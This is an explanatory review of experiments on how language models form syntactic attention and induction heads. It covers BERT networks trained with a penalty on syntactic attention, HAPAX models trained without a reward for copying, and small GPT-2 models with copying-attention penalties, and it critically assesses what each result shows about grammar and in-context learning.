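Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight between the two words in one direction and αⱼᵢ the weight in the other. Each maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. Suppose the two heads with the highest weights in one direction have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and the highest weight in the other direction is 0.1, so γ is 0.7. Lowering the first head's weight to 0.5 reduces γ to 0.6, but reducing γ further through that direction requires lowering both heads' weights. Moving a grammatical link to another head therefore doesn't avoid the penalty.

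A positive λ suppresses SAS and a negative λ promotes it. For suppression, Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.001, which is stronger than it looks because the penalty is summed over all the links in a passage. Their passages were 512 tokens long, and one with 400 links and an average γ of 1 would have a penalty of 0.4, which is considerable compared with an ordinary loss of less than 2. An automatic parser supplied the links for the Wikipedia part of the training text. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) later applied the same penalty to small GPT-2 models.

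### What the suppressed networks kept and lost

Each figure below is an average over three seeds, and the loss excludes the penalty. The values after ± are standard errors.

| Training | Loss, 100K steps | Loss, 300K steps | GLUE, 100K | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 100K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
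| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

Suppression at first lowered scores on both GLUE and BLiMP. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed networks had almost caught up on GLUE, scoring 0.73 against 0.74 without suppression, so suppression had mostly delayed improvement on that test. They did not catch up on BLiMP, where their 62% was close to the 5-gram model's 61.2%, although similar averages don't imply similar mistakes. The 5-gram model's scores ranged from 79.5% on irregular verb forms to 36.9% on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated word.

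The size of the grammar deficit is uncertain. The gap of 0.13 at 300,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.07, because each group had only three seeds and their scores varied widely. The networks with only 3,000 steps of suppression give a more precise comparison. They scored 0.14 higher than the fully suppressed ones, with a standard error of about 0.05.

A general lag in training probably doesn't explain the suppressed networks' low BLiMP score. At 300,000 steps, their loss was 1.76, practically the same as that of the ordinary networks at 100,000 steps. At those points the two groups did almost equally well on GLUE, but the ordinary networks scored 0.74 on BLiMP and the suppressed ones 0.62. Whatever the penalty removed therefore mattered more for grammar than for predicting words in general.

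The runs that promoted SAS had nearly the opposite weaknesses. They had the worst loss of any group and a GLUE score of only 0.63, but they matched the ordinary networks on BLiMP. Grammar scores therefore tracked the amount of syntactic attention more closely than they did overall quality. Promotion did speed up early learning, as one would expect if SAS is a quick first solution that leaves less room for others.

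More recent work also gives little reason to force attention to follow grammar. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained models of up to one billion parameters that generate a sentence's grammatical tree along with its words. Models with standard attention did as well as, or better than, models whose attention had to follow the tree, on both grammar tests and other tasks. However, the training text for these models includes the trees, so they have less need than BERT to learn grammar through attention.

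### The alternative strategy

The suppressed networks' loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the steep drop in ordinary training, and was briefly lower than that of either the ordinary or the promoted networks. Chen and colleagues infer that the suppressed networks were learning an *alternative strategy*, which competes with SAS in ordinary training and develops earlier when SAS is suppressed.

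During the first 10,000 steps, the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was still rising towards its full value, which could have affected exactly when this break occurred. The rise cannot explain the break by itself, because the ordinary runs followed the same schedule and their steep drop came much later.

Chen and her co-authors suggest that the alternative strategy uses the general meaning of a longer stretch of text, whereas SAS uses local grammar. For instance, the words "doctor", "ward" and "fever" make "patient" likely to fill a gap, whatever their grammatical relation to it. Their main evidence is an n-gram test. They drew short segments from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each and recorded the probability the network assigned to the right token. A segment with n = 3 has three visible tokens and one gap.

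In the suppressed networks, performance on the longest segments started to improve at the 6,000-step break, followed by progressively shorter segments. In ordinary networks, all lengths improved together at the structure onset. This difference may be an artefact, because the saved checkpoints are sparser around the later structure onset, so improvements in quick succession could look simultaneous. Chen and colleagues can confirm only that the suppressed networks improved faster at the start.

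The n-gram test supports only a modest version of their claim. The longest segments had about ten visible tokens, which is hardly long-range in a passage of 512. Longer segments contain more nearby words as well as more distant ones, so better performance on them does not show which words the network used. Scrambling the order of the distant words, or replacing them with words on another topic, would test the idea more directly.

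Attention patterns provide a second kind of evidence. Ordinary BERT attends mostly to the nearest words. In the suppressed networks, attention depended much less on distance. The penalty itself accounts for part of this change. Many grammatical links join neighbouring words, so a network penalised for attending to grammatical neighbours will usually attend less to the nearest words, whatever strategy it then learns.

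They also measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few words and high when it spreads its attention evenly. For example, four words with weights of 0.25 each have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. The paper is inconsistent about the result. Its main discussion describes entropy as higher in the suppressed networks, but adds that the network stayed focused on a small number of tokens, which would mean lower entropy. The figure captions also describe sparser attention and lower entropy. "Higher" is therefore probably a slip, and the intended finding is probably that suppressed networks concentrated on a few words that were not reliably the nearest ones.

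This is compatible with a strategy based on meaning, since the most informative word may be two places away in one sentence and eight in the next. It is still weak evidence because, as Chen and colleagues caution, attention weights do not directly measure a word's importance to the output. A head may attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Clark and colleagues found a likely example in ordinary BERT, where over half the attention in several middle layers went to a separator token, apparently as a way for heads to do nothing when their function did not apply.

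The alternative strategy reasonably describes what the suppressed networks became good at, but nobody has identified the heads or neurons that carry it out. The mechanism may not be new either, since ordinary networks also learn to use longer segments, only later, and could use the same mechanism alongside SAS.

### Lifting the penalty

If SAS and the alternative strategy compete, briefly delaying SAS might give a network the benefits of both. Chen and colleagues tested this by suppressing SAS until a chosen training step and then setting λ to 0 for the rest of training.

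Releasing the penalty at 3,000 steps worked best. SAS then appeared sooner and rose more steeply than in ordinary training, and the loss after 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. This difference was statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit, because the 3,000-step setting was chosen for having the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. Early suppression sped up training but did not improve the final network. By 300,000 steps, both losses were 1.55, and the GLUE and BLiMP scores each differed by 0.01, well within the noise.

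Brief suppression did have some lasting effect. At the end of the comparison, the predictions of a briefly suppressed network and an ordinary one differed more than those of two ordinary networks with different seeds.

Longer suppression had the reverse effect on SAS. The later the release, the later and smaller the jump in UAS, until there was no clear jump. The turning point lay near the 6,000-step break. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can't go through the structure onset after the alternative strategy's onset. The pattern was much the same when they measured every network 50,000 steps after its own release, so it isn't explained by later-released networks having less time to learn SAS before a fixed end point.

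Networks released from the penalty during the alternative strategy's onset did worse than those released earlier or later on loss, GLUE and BLiMP overall, and on every BLiMP category except ellipsis. The proposed explanation is that a network undergoing an abrupt change is unusually sensitive to changes in how it is learning. Removing the penalty at that moment alters the loss just as the weights are reorganising around it. The learning rate was also still rising then, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the network's internal state from that of the training schedule.

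The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a critical period, a stretch of training in which a network must learn something or lose the chance. The introduction suggests that such a period ends when the alternative strategy emerges, which fits the results when the penalty is lifted late. A later passage denies that there is a critical period because networks learn SAS as soon as the penalty allows, but that fits the results when the penalty is lifted early. The comparison covers only 300,000 of a planned one million steps because longer runs often became unstable, so SAS might still return slowly after the penalty is lifted late.

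### Whether grammar depends on SAS

Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for grammatical ability. Both the suppressed runs and the release runs support a link between the two. Whenever changing the timing of the penalty shifted the onset of SAS, grammatical ability still began to develop after it. If the similar timing were a coincidence, shifting the onset of SAS would not have shifted the onset of grammatical ability.

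Evidence from trained models supports the same conclusion for some kinds of grammar. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three attention heads in a trained model raised scores or kept them steady on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences, in which a word such as "what" stands in for something missing later in the sentence, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". Like an ablation, however, this experiment tests only what a trained network uses.

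Across the 25 MultiBERTs, however, networks with a higher UAS were no better at BLiMP or at predicting masked words. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2821 for the loss, but a straight line fitted to the data would give a value between 0 and 1. Treating the raw BLiMP score or loss as if it were a prediction of UAS gives roughly the reported values. The claim of no correlation therefore depends on their scatter plots.

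Even a properly measured absence of correlation would be weak evidence against SAS being necessary for grammatical ability. All 25 networks had plenty of SAS, with UAS between roughly 0.38 and 0.46, and BLiMP scores close to 0.83 or 0.84, so they don't show how a network with little SAS would perform. The MultiBERTs do suggest that, beyond a certain amount, more SAS brings no more grammatical ability. This is consistent with the promoted runs, where grammatical ability began to climb before SAS had finished rising.

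A more serious problem is that the penalty discourages more than SAS. Grammatically linked words are often adjacent. In the baselines of Clark and colleagues, a noun comes immediately after its determiner in 51.7% of cases, an adjective's noun immediately after the adjective in 68.3%, and a main verb immediately after its auxiliary in 71.5%. They also found nine heads in ordinary BERT that put more than half their attention on the token directly before or after. Such heads could work without any grammatical information, but the penalty discourages them too.

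Attention to adjacent words helps with many BLiMP pairs. To prefer "Rachelle had bought that chair" to "Rachelle had bought that chairs", a network mostly needs to compare two neighbouring words. The suppressed networks may have scored badly on such pairs because they lost access to nearby words rather than heads specialised in grammar. A control run could settle this by penalising attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link. If BLiMP accuracy fell equally far, proximity would be the explanation. Chen and colleagues rely instead on how narrowly their penalty targets grammar, and they acknowledge that the real cause may be a pattern closely related to SAS.

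The penalty may also have left some grammatical processing intact, because it applies only to direct attention between grammatically linked words. In "The dogs near the old gate bark", the verb "bark" has to agree with "dogs", so the penalty discourages attention between them. But information about "dogs" could pass to "gate" in one layer and from "gate" to "bark" in a later one. Neither pair has a grammatical link, so the penalty would not apply and UAS would not detect the indirect route. Htut and colleagues likewise warn that attention weights may reveal little of the syntactic information in BERT-style models. Such indirect routes could account for part of what the suppressed networks still got right, although no experiment has tested this.

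The late releases also cast doubt on whether SAS is necessary for grammatical ability. According to Chen and colleagues, networks released after the alternative strategy's onset did not recover SAS but suffered only limited damage on all three measures, including BLiMP. If so, those networks acquired much of the usual grammatical ability without the usual structure, and part of the deficit in the permanently suppressed networks came from having to keep satisfying the penalty. But the paper also describes a significant loss of masked-word performance when the jump in SAS fails to occur, and its tables give scores for only one release time, 3,000 steps. The most useful addition to the study would therefore be scores showing how much grammar a network can learn after a late release.

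In their discussion, Chen and colleagues also soften the claim that SAS is necessary, writing that the model eventually finds "alternative ways to represent some of" the capabilities that depend on it, though they do not specify which. The recovery of GLUE between 100,000 and 300,000 steps fits that description, but the average BLiMP score does not recover. For grammar, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that BERT networks of this size, under a constant penalty on attention between grammatically linked words, did not find an adequate substitute within 300,000 steps.

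## In-context learning in language models trained not to copy

A language model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that most of this in-context learning comes from induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it earlier. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by removing the reward for copying throughout training. Their model developed far fewer strong induction heads but learned tasks like the one above about as well as an ordinary model.

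### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers, but described their evidence as preliminary and indirect. They measured how much a longer context helps a model predict text by subtracting its average loss at the 500th token of a passage from its average loss at the 50th. If the average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, this *token-loss difference* is 0.4.

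In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could match on the token before each position without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

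A model can answer "Cairo" when the word appears nowhere in the prompt, which copying tokens does not explain. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The researchers therefore proposed a broader, "fuzzy" form of induction, in which a head attends to earlier text similar to the current text and continues by analogy.

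For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the abrupt improvement during training might occur when a model learns to combine its layers, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, ablating induction heads in a trained model can't settle whether their formation caused the improvement.

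### Function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that few-shot learning depends mainly on *function-vector heads*. These heads write a vector that represents the task being demonstrated, such as naming a country's capital. Adding that vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

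To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12 on one prompt, the head's score on that prompt is 0.07.

One study compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common. However, function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads, so ablating many heads with high induction scores will probably remove some function-vector heads too. This may explain an earlier result by Crosbie and Shutova, summarised in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), that removing a small fraction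 of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell only slightly, about as much as after random ablations. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In all but the smaller models, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

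*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models: a standard transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that reused some of its layers. Ablating many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the standard transformer, so the importance of induction heads seems to vary with how a model is built.

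Function-vector heads may need induction heads in order to develop during training, even if the finished model hardly needs induction heads for few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. They conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. They also considered that these heads may perform several functions at once, and that their induction scores decline as their attention spreads over more functions.

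*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about conversion. In three models of about a billion parameters, induction appeared early, but the heads performing it changed substantially during the rest of training, and some dominant heads lost the pattern. A falling induction score may therefore be part of a general turnover, and doesn't by itself show that a head is taking on a different function. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing conversion more directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

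### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues came close to running that test. They named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the training text unchanged but ignores the loss at positions that an induction head could predict. HAPAX masks position j if the token there and the one before it have already appeared together, in the same order, at some earlier position i:

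(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

In the sentence "the old bridge fell so they closed the old bridge road", with each word as one token, the second "the" counts towards the loss because "closed the" is a new pair. The second "old" and the second "bridge" are masked from the loss because "the old" and "old bridge" have both occurred before. "Road" counts because the first "bridge" was followed by "fell". The model still reads the masked words and can use them to predict later ones.

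This rule penalizes induction as well as removing the reward for it. At every position that counts toward the loss, the correct next token has never followed the current token earlier in the passage, so an induction head that copies an earlier continuation is always wrong there. In the example, it would predict "fell" instead of "road". HAPAX therefore trains a model to avoid repeating itself. Şahin and colleagues saw signs of this, as the model got worse at continuing repeated natural text during training.

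The researchers trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary model from scratch, each with one billion parameters, using the Pythia configuration and the same seed. Training took 19,900 steps and 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 31.7%. Two supplementary pairs of runs used other seeds, but also different hardware and a different number format, so they are not exact repeats. Another pair of models had 2.8 billion parameters each.

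A stricter variant also masks near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It treats two tokens as the same if their embeddings, the vectors a model starts from, have a cosine similarity above 0.3, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It masked 52.5% of the tokens, including many that exact copying could not have predicted. Şahin and colleagues had also tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads, but those models still learned to copy.

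### How much copying remained

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by the same sequence without its last token, and checked whether the model predicted the missing one. By the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training, and 89% lower with the stricter variant.

A control model was trained with as many masked positions as the HAPAX model, but the positions were chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7% on the repetition test, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. Training on fewer tokens therefore did not cause the loss of copying. The control run stopped at that point, so the control can't be compared with the final models.

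HAPAX did not eliminate copying. If the ordinary model stayed near 94%, the HAPAX model finished at roughly 30%, more than twice its score at step 5,000. A model would almost never guess the right random token by chance, so some copying mechanism must have survived or developed later. The first version of the work was titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, and the later wording, "Beyond Copying", fits this result better.

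HAPAX training also greatly reduced induction-like attention but did not eliminate it. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should copy, measured on repeated random sequences. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training, after a sudden rise. Only one did so in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. In the supplementary runs, the counts were 8 and 9 with ordinary training and 1 and 2 with HAPAX.

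The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not whether it copies the tokens there. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the right token, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six resemble the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2. Suppressing copying would be useful in the HAPAX model because its training loss never rewards repetition.

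Induction heads also become rarer when another component does the copying. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component that copies from the context. With 1.7 billion parameters, they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied random sequences better.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

Some few-shot tasks are *extractive*, meaning the answer is in the prompt. For example, after "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the right continuation is "pen". HAPAX sharply lowered accuracy on several of these tasks. Accuracy at choosing the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. Ablating induction heads similarly impairs copying in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), a Llama model asked to recall a list moved on to the correct next item with probability 0.98. Ablating 50 induction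 heads lowered this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

In *abstractive* tasks, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues tested 34 of these, with five examples in each prompt. In tasks with few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can succeed by copying a label, so the researchers also scored the models on prompts whose examples excluded the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the one-billion-parameter models.

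| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
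| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX and the ordinary model have similar overall averages under standard scoring, but HAPAX scores clearly higher when the examples exclude the answer. In that setting, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference. Şahin and colleagues conclude that label copying had inflated the ordinary model's standard scores.

However, excluding the correct answer from the examples gives HAPAX an advantage. In a typical few-shot prompt, every answer follows the same punctuation mark, so repeating an earlier answer means repeating a pair of tokens, which HAPAX's training never rewards. When the correct answer is never among those shown, a model that avoids repeating them rules out several wrong answers.

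The scoring method can matter a great deal on sentence-level tasks, such as deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. On that task, the ordinary model scored 64.6% under standard scoring but only 2.7% under exclusion, presumably because it repeated the label it had just seen five times. HAPAX scored higher under exclusion, rising from 17.4% to 36.8%, and the version with 2.8 billion parameters rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. With two possible answers, 28.8% is far below chance, and the 86.7% may come largely from avoiding the label in the examples. The sharp drop on sentence-level tasks under standard scoring and the high scores under exclusion are therefore both weak evidence about whether HAPAX models can classify text.

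Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison, because a model can't find "Cairo" by ruling out Athens and Beijing. Under standard scoring, HAPAX raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.3% on capitals, from 55.3% to 78.2% on past tenses and from 63.9% to 76.6% on plurals. Without the three sentence-level tasks, its average is about 20%, compared with 19% for the ordinary model. Accuracy rose on most tasks when the prompt had five examples instead of one, so the models were using the examples and not just recalling facts.

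The larger models support the same conclusion. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored 25.2% under standard scoring, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model, and 30.3% under exclusion, compared with 18.4%. The two supplementary seeds mainly add evidence about timing. In both, the HAPAX and ordinary models stayed below 3% under exclusion until about step 3,000 and then improved together. The ordinary models had already gone through the abrupt change associated with induction heads by then, but it had not made them improve any earlier.

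One possible confound is that all of HAPAX's training signal comes from tokens that copying can't predict. Its loss on these tokens was lower than the ordinary model's, and the extra training on them could have improved its abstractive accuracy enough to hide some harm from the lack of induction heads. The randomly masked control does not address this, because it masks predictable and unpredictable tokens alike. A better control would train on the same text but give repeated tokens less weight, though still enough for induction heads to form.

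### What the token-loss difference measures

The HAPAX results support the 2022 hypothesis when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference, the original measure. In the supplementary runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 at step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. With HAPAX, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the models predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. But HAPAX exaggerates this effect because it discourages repetition, and later tokens have more preceding text to repeat.

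Şahin and colleagues then restricted the measure to positions where copying can't supply the right token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its score did not differ significantly from HAPAX's. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mostly in copying, and it is a poor guide to when a model learns abstractive tasks.

This also explains an apparent conflict with *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), which reports direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan estimated how much each training passage contributed to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential passages were highly repetitive and included computer code, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. These passages made up at most 10% of the total,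 but ignoring them during training delayed or weakened induction heads and reduced in-context learning. Repeating them had the opposite effect, while random changes of the same size made little difference.

Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning by comparing the loss early and late in a passage, so their result mainly concerns copying. Repetitive passages could also teach a model to exploit repetition by other means, which would make these passages a common cause of both changes. The researchers accept that hidden confounders are possible. Their experiment does not show whether a model with weaker induction heads becomes worse at abstractive few-shot tasks.

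### No dependence or a new route

Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX models, and ablating them reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Concept heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens, developed similarly in the HAPAX and ordinary models. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), translation needs both kinds of head, because concept heads supply the meaning and function-vector heads help select the output language.

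Ordinary models have these heads too, so the evidence so far does not show that HAPAX models learned a new mechanism. The simplest explanation is that abstractive few-shot learning can develop without a large group of strong induction heads and without the abrupt change in which they normally appear.

One result suggests that the mechanism may nevertheless differ in part. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding token to each token's representation, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero. The same ablation reduced accuracy less in the HAPAX model and least in the stricter variant. Şahin and colleagues infer that HAPAX training produces more distributed strategies. These could be a new mechanism or the same one spread across more heads.

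Incomplete suppression is harder to rule out, because one strong prefix-matching head and some copying ability remained. A small transformer studied by Singh and colleagues could learn its task with a single induction head, so the number of heads lost does not measure how much of their function was lost.

Şahin and colleagues traced part of the remaining prefix matching to the random initial weights. They took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which carried information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. After training, the heads that had responded most ranked among the ordinary model's top five for prefix matching, and two of the HAPAX model's final top three had also responded. Some heads therefore have a slight tendency to match prefixes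 before any training. This may help explain which heads come to match prefixes, but an increase to 0.122 does not account for a score above 0.8. HAPAX may also have strengthened the pattern, since a head has to find an earlier continuation to suppress it.

The stricter variant reduces copying further, but its results are difficult to interpret. Under standard scoring, its average abstractive accuracy was only 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model. Under exclusion, it did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly, but its average was still lower, at 12.8% against 15.1%. The remaining induction heads in the main HAPAX model may have contributed to that model's accuracy, or the stricter masking may have removed other useful training. A random control that also masked 52.5% of tokens could help separate these possibilities. The stricter variant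 still almost matched the ordinary model on capitals, at 29.1% against 29.6%, and did better on translation.

These results weaken the idea that many induction heads must form suddenly before function-vector heads can appear, but a few weak induction heads could still have served as a starting point. Tracking individual heads through HAPAX training would show whether the ones that became function-vector heads matched prefixes first, as many do in ordinary models.

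The HAPAX runs also cover only about 14% of the usual Pythia training length. They end soon after step 16,000, when Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector heads appear. In ordinary models these heads keep getting stronger until the end of training, and a disadvantage that develops later would not show up in the HAPAX runs. But abstractive accuracy began to rise around step 3,000, long before step 16,000, so weaker function-vector heads or other mechanisms may account for the early gains.

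The broader, fuzzy version of the 2022 hypothesis also remains open, because HAPAX targets the copying of exact tokens. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) concerns *symbolic induction heads*, which continue patterns of abstract roles, such as ABA, whatever tokens fill them. Earlier work found that these largely overlap with function-vector heads. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86% without any examples in the prompt. Accuracy was still 65% with the symbolic induction heads ablated, so the vector could replace much of what those heads normally contribute. If function-vector heads perform a kind of abstract induction, HAPAX models may have kept that ability while losing most of their ability to copy literally.

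## Induction heads blocked in small transformers

The HAPAX models lost most of their copying but kept abstractive few-shot learning. They had at least a billion parameters, which gave them plenty of capacity for other mechanisms. A transformer with one or two layers has far less. Researchers have interfered with induction in these small networks by changing the architecture, loss function, activations, gradient or data. Performance usually fell, but some of the drops come from the network's design, and others may come from stopping training too early.

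### Why induction takes two steps

An attention head compares a vector at the current position, called the query, with a vector at each earlier position, called the key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position receives.

If a text begins "Vera Lindqvist wrote" and later repeats "Vera", an induction head at the second "Vera" has to attend to the earlier "Lindqvist" to predict that word again. Its query encodes "Vera", so the key at "Lindqvist" must encode "Vera" too. In a model's first layer, however, a key depends only on its own token and position, so the key at "Lindqvist" can't encode that the previous word was "Vera". The head could attend to the first "Vera" instead, but that position has no information about the next word, because heads in these models cannot attend to later positions.

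The two-step circuit solves the problem. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about "Vera" at the "Lindqvist" position, and the induction head in the second layer computes its key from the result.

The change of architecture that gave one-layer models in-context learning supplies the same information directly. In the "smeared key" design of Olsson and colleagues, each key is a blend of the usual key and the one before it:

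k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own number α, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at "Lindqvist" is 90% the key of "Vera", so a single head can find it. The usual failure of one-layer models therefore comes from one missing piece of information, not from a general shortage of depth or weights. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

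### A penalty on copying attention

A two-layer model can build the circuit, so blocking it takes an intervention during training. Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox did this in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* while studying human reading times rather than copying. As language models train, their predictions first get better and then worse at explaining how long people take to read each word. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the decline begins when specialised attention heads abruptly form, so they tried to stop the heads from forming.

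They trained five two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens each. One had no penalty. Two had a penalty on copying attention, with λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, and two had the penalty on syntactic attention from the BERT experiments, at the same strengths. The copying penalty is

L = L_LM + λ Σ a(i, j)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to a position j that an induction head would choose. In natural text it is hard to say which earlier passages are similar enough to count, so they computed the penalty on artificial text. They drew a random sequence of 50 to 512 tokens and repeated it until it filled the model's context of 1,024. With a sequence of 50 tokens, the penalty at position 120 covers attention to positions 71 and 21, which hold the same token as position 121. The lower limit of 50 was meant to spare attention that has nothing to do with copying.

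In the ordinary model, the highest prefix-matching score of any head jumped at about 64 million tokens. With the copying penalty at either strength, that score stayed close to zero for the whole run. In-context learning was also lower in both penalized models. Aoyama and Wilcox measured it as the average loss at tokens 40 to 60 minus that at tokens 450 to 550, a smoothed version of the token-loss difference. They reported the results only as curves, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

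At around 64 million tokens, when induction heads would normally form, a large dip made the difference negative in both penalised models. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying began to emerge and briefly raised the penalty.

The near-zero prefix matching is weaker evidence than it seems because the test closely resembles the training penalty. The test repeats a random sequence of 50 tokens, the shortest repeat that the penalty covers. A head that copied only over shorter distances would be neither penalized in training nor detected by the test. The models could also copy indirectly. In "Vera Lindqvist wrote", first-layer heads at "wrote" could collect "Vera" from two places back and "Lindqvist" from one place back. A second-layer head at a later "Vera" could then attend to "wrote" and read "Lindqvist" there. The penalty does not cover attention to "wrote", and the prefix-matching score does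 not measure it. Since in-context learning fell, the models either did not learn this route or did not learn it well enough, but nobody has looked for it.

The syntactic penalty lowered scores on BLiMP, the test of grammar, as it had in BERT. In the ordinary model, the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), which measures syntactic attention, rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ = 0.001 it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose. After its UAS rose, the ordinary model had the highest BLiMP score, and the model with λ = 0.01 had the lowest.

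One of the two penalised models was better at grammar, but their final UAS cannot explain the difference because both ended with almost no measurable syntactic attention. The brief rise in syntactic attention may have had lasting benefits, or the stronger penalty may have done more unintended harm. With one model per setting, the difference could also be due to chance.

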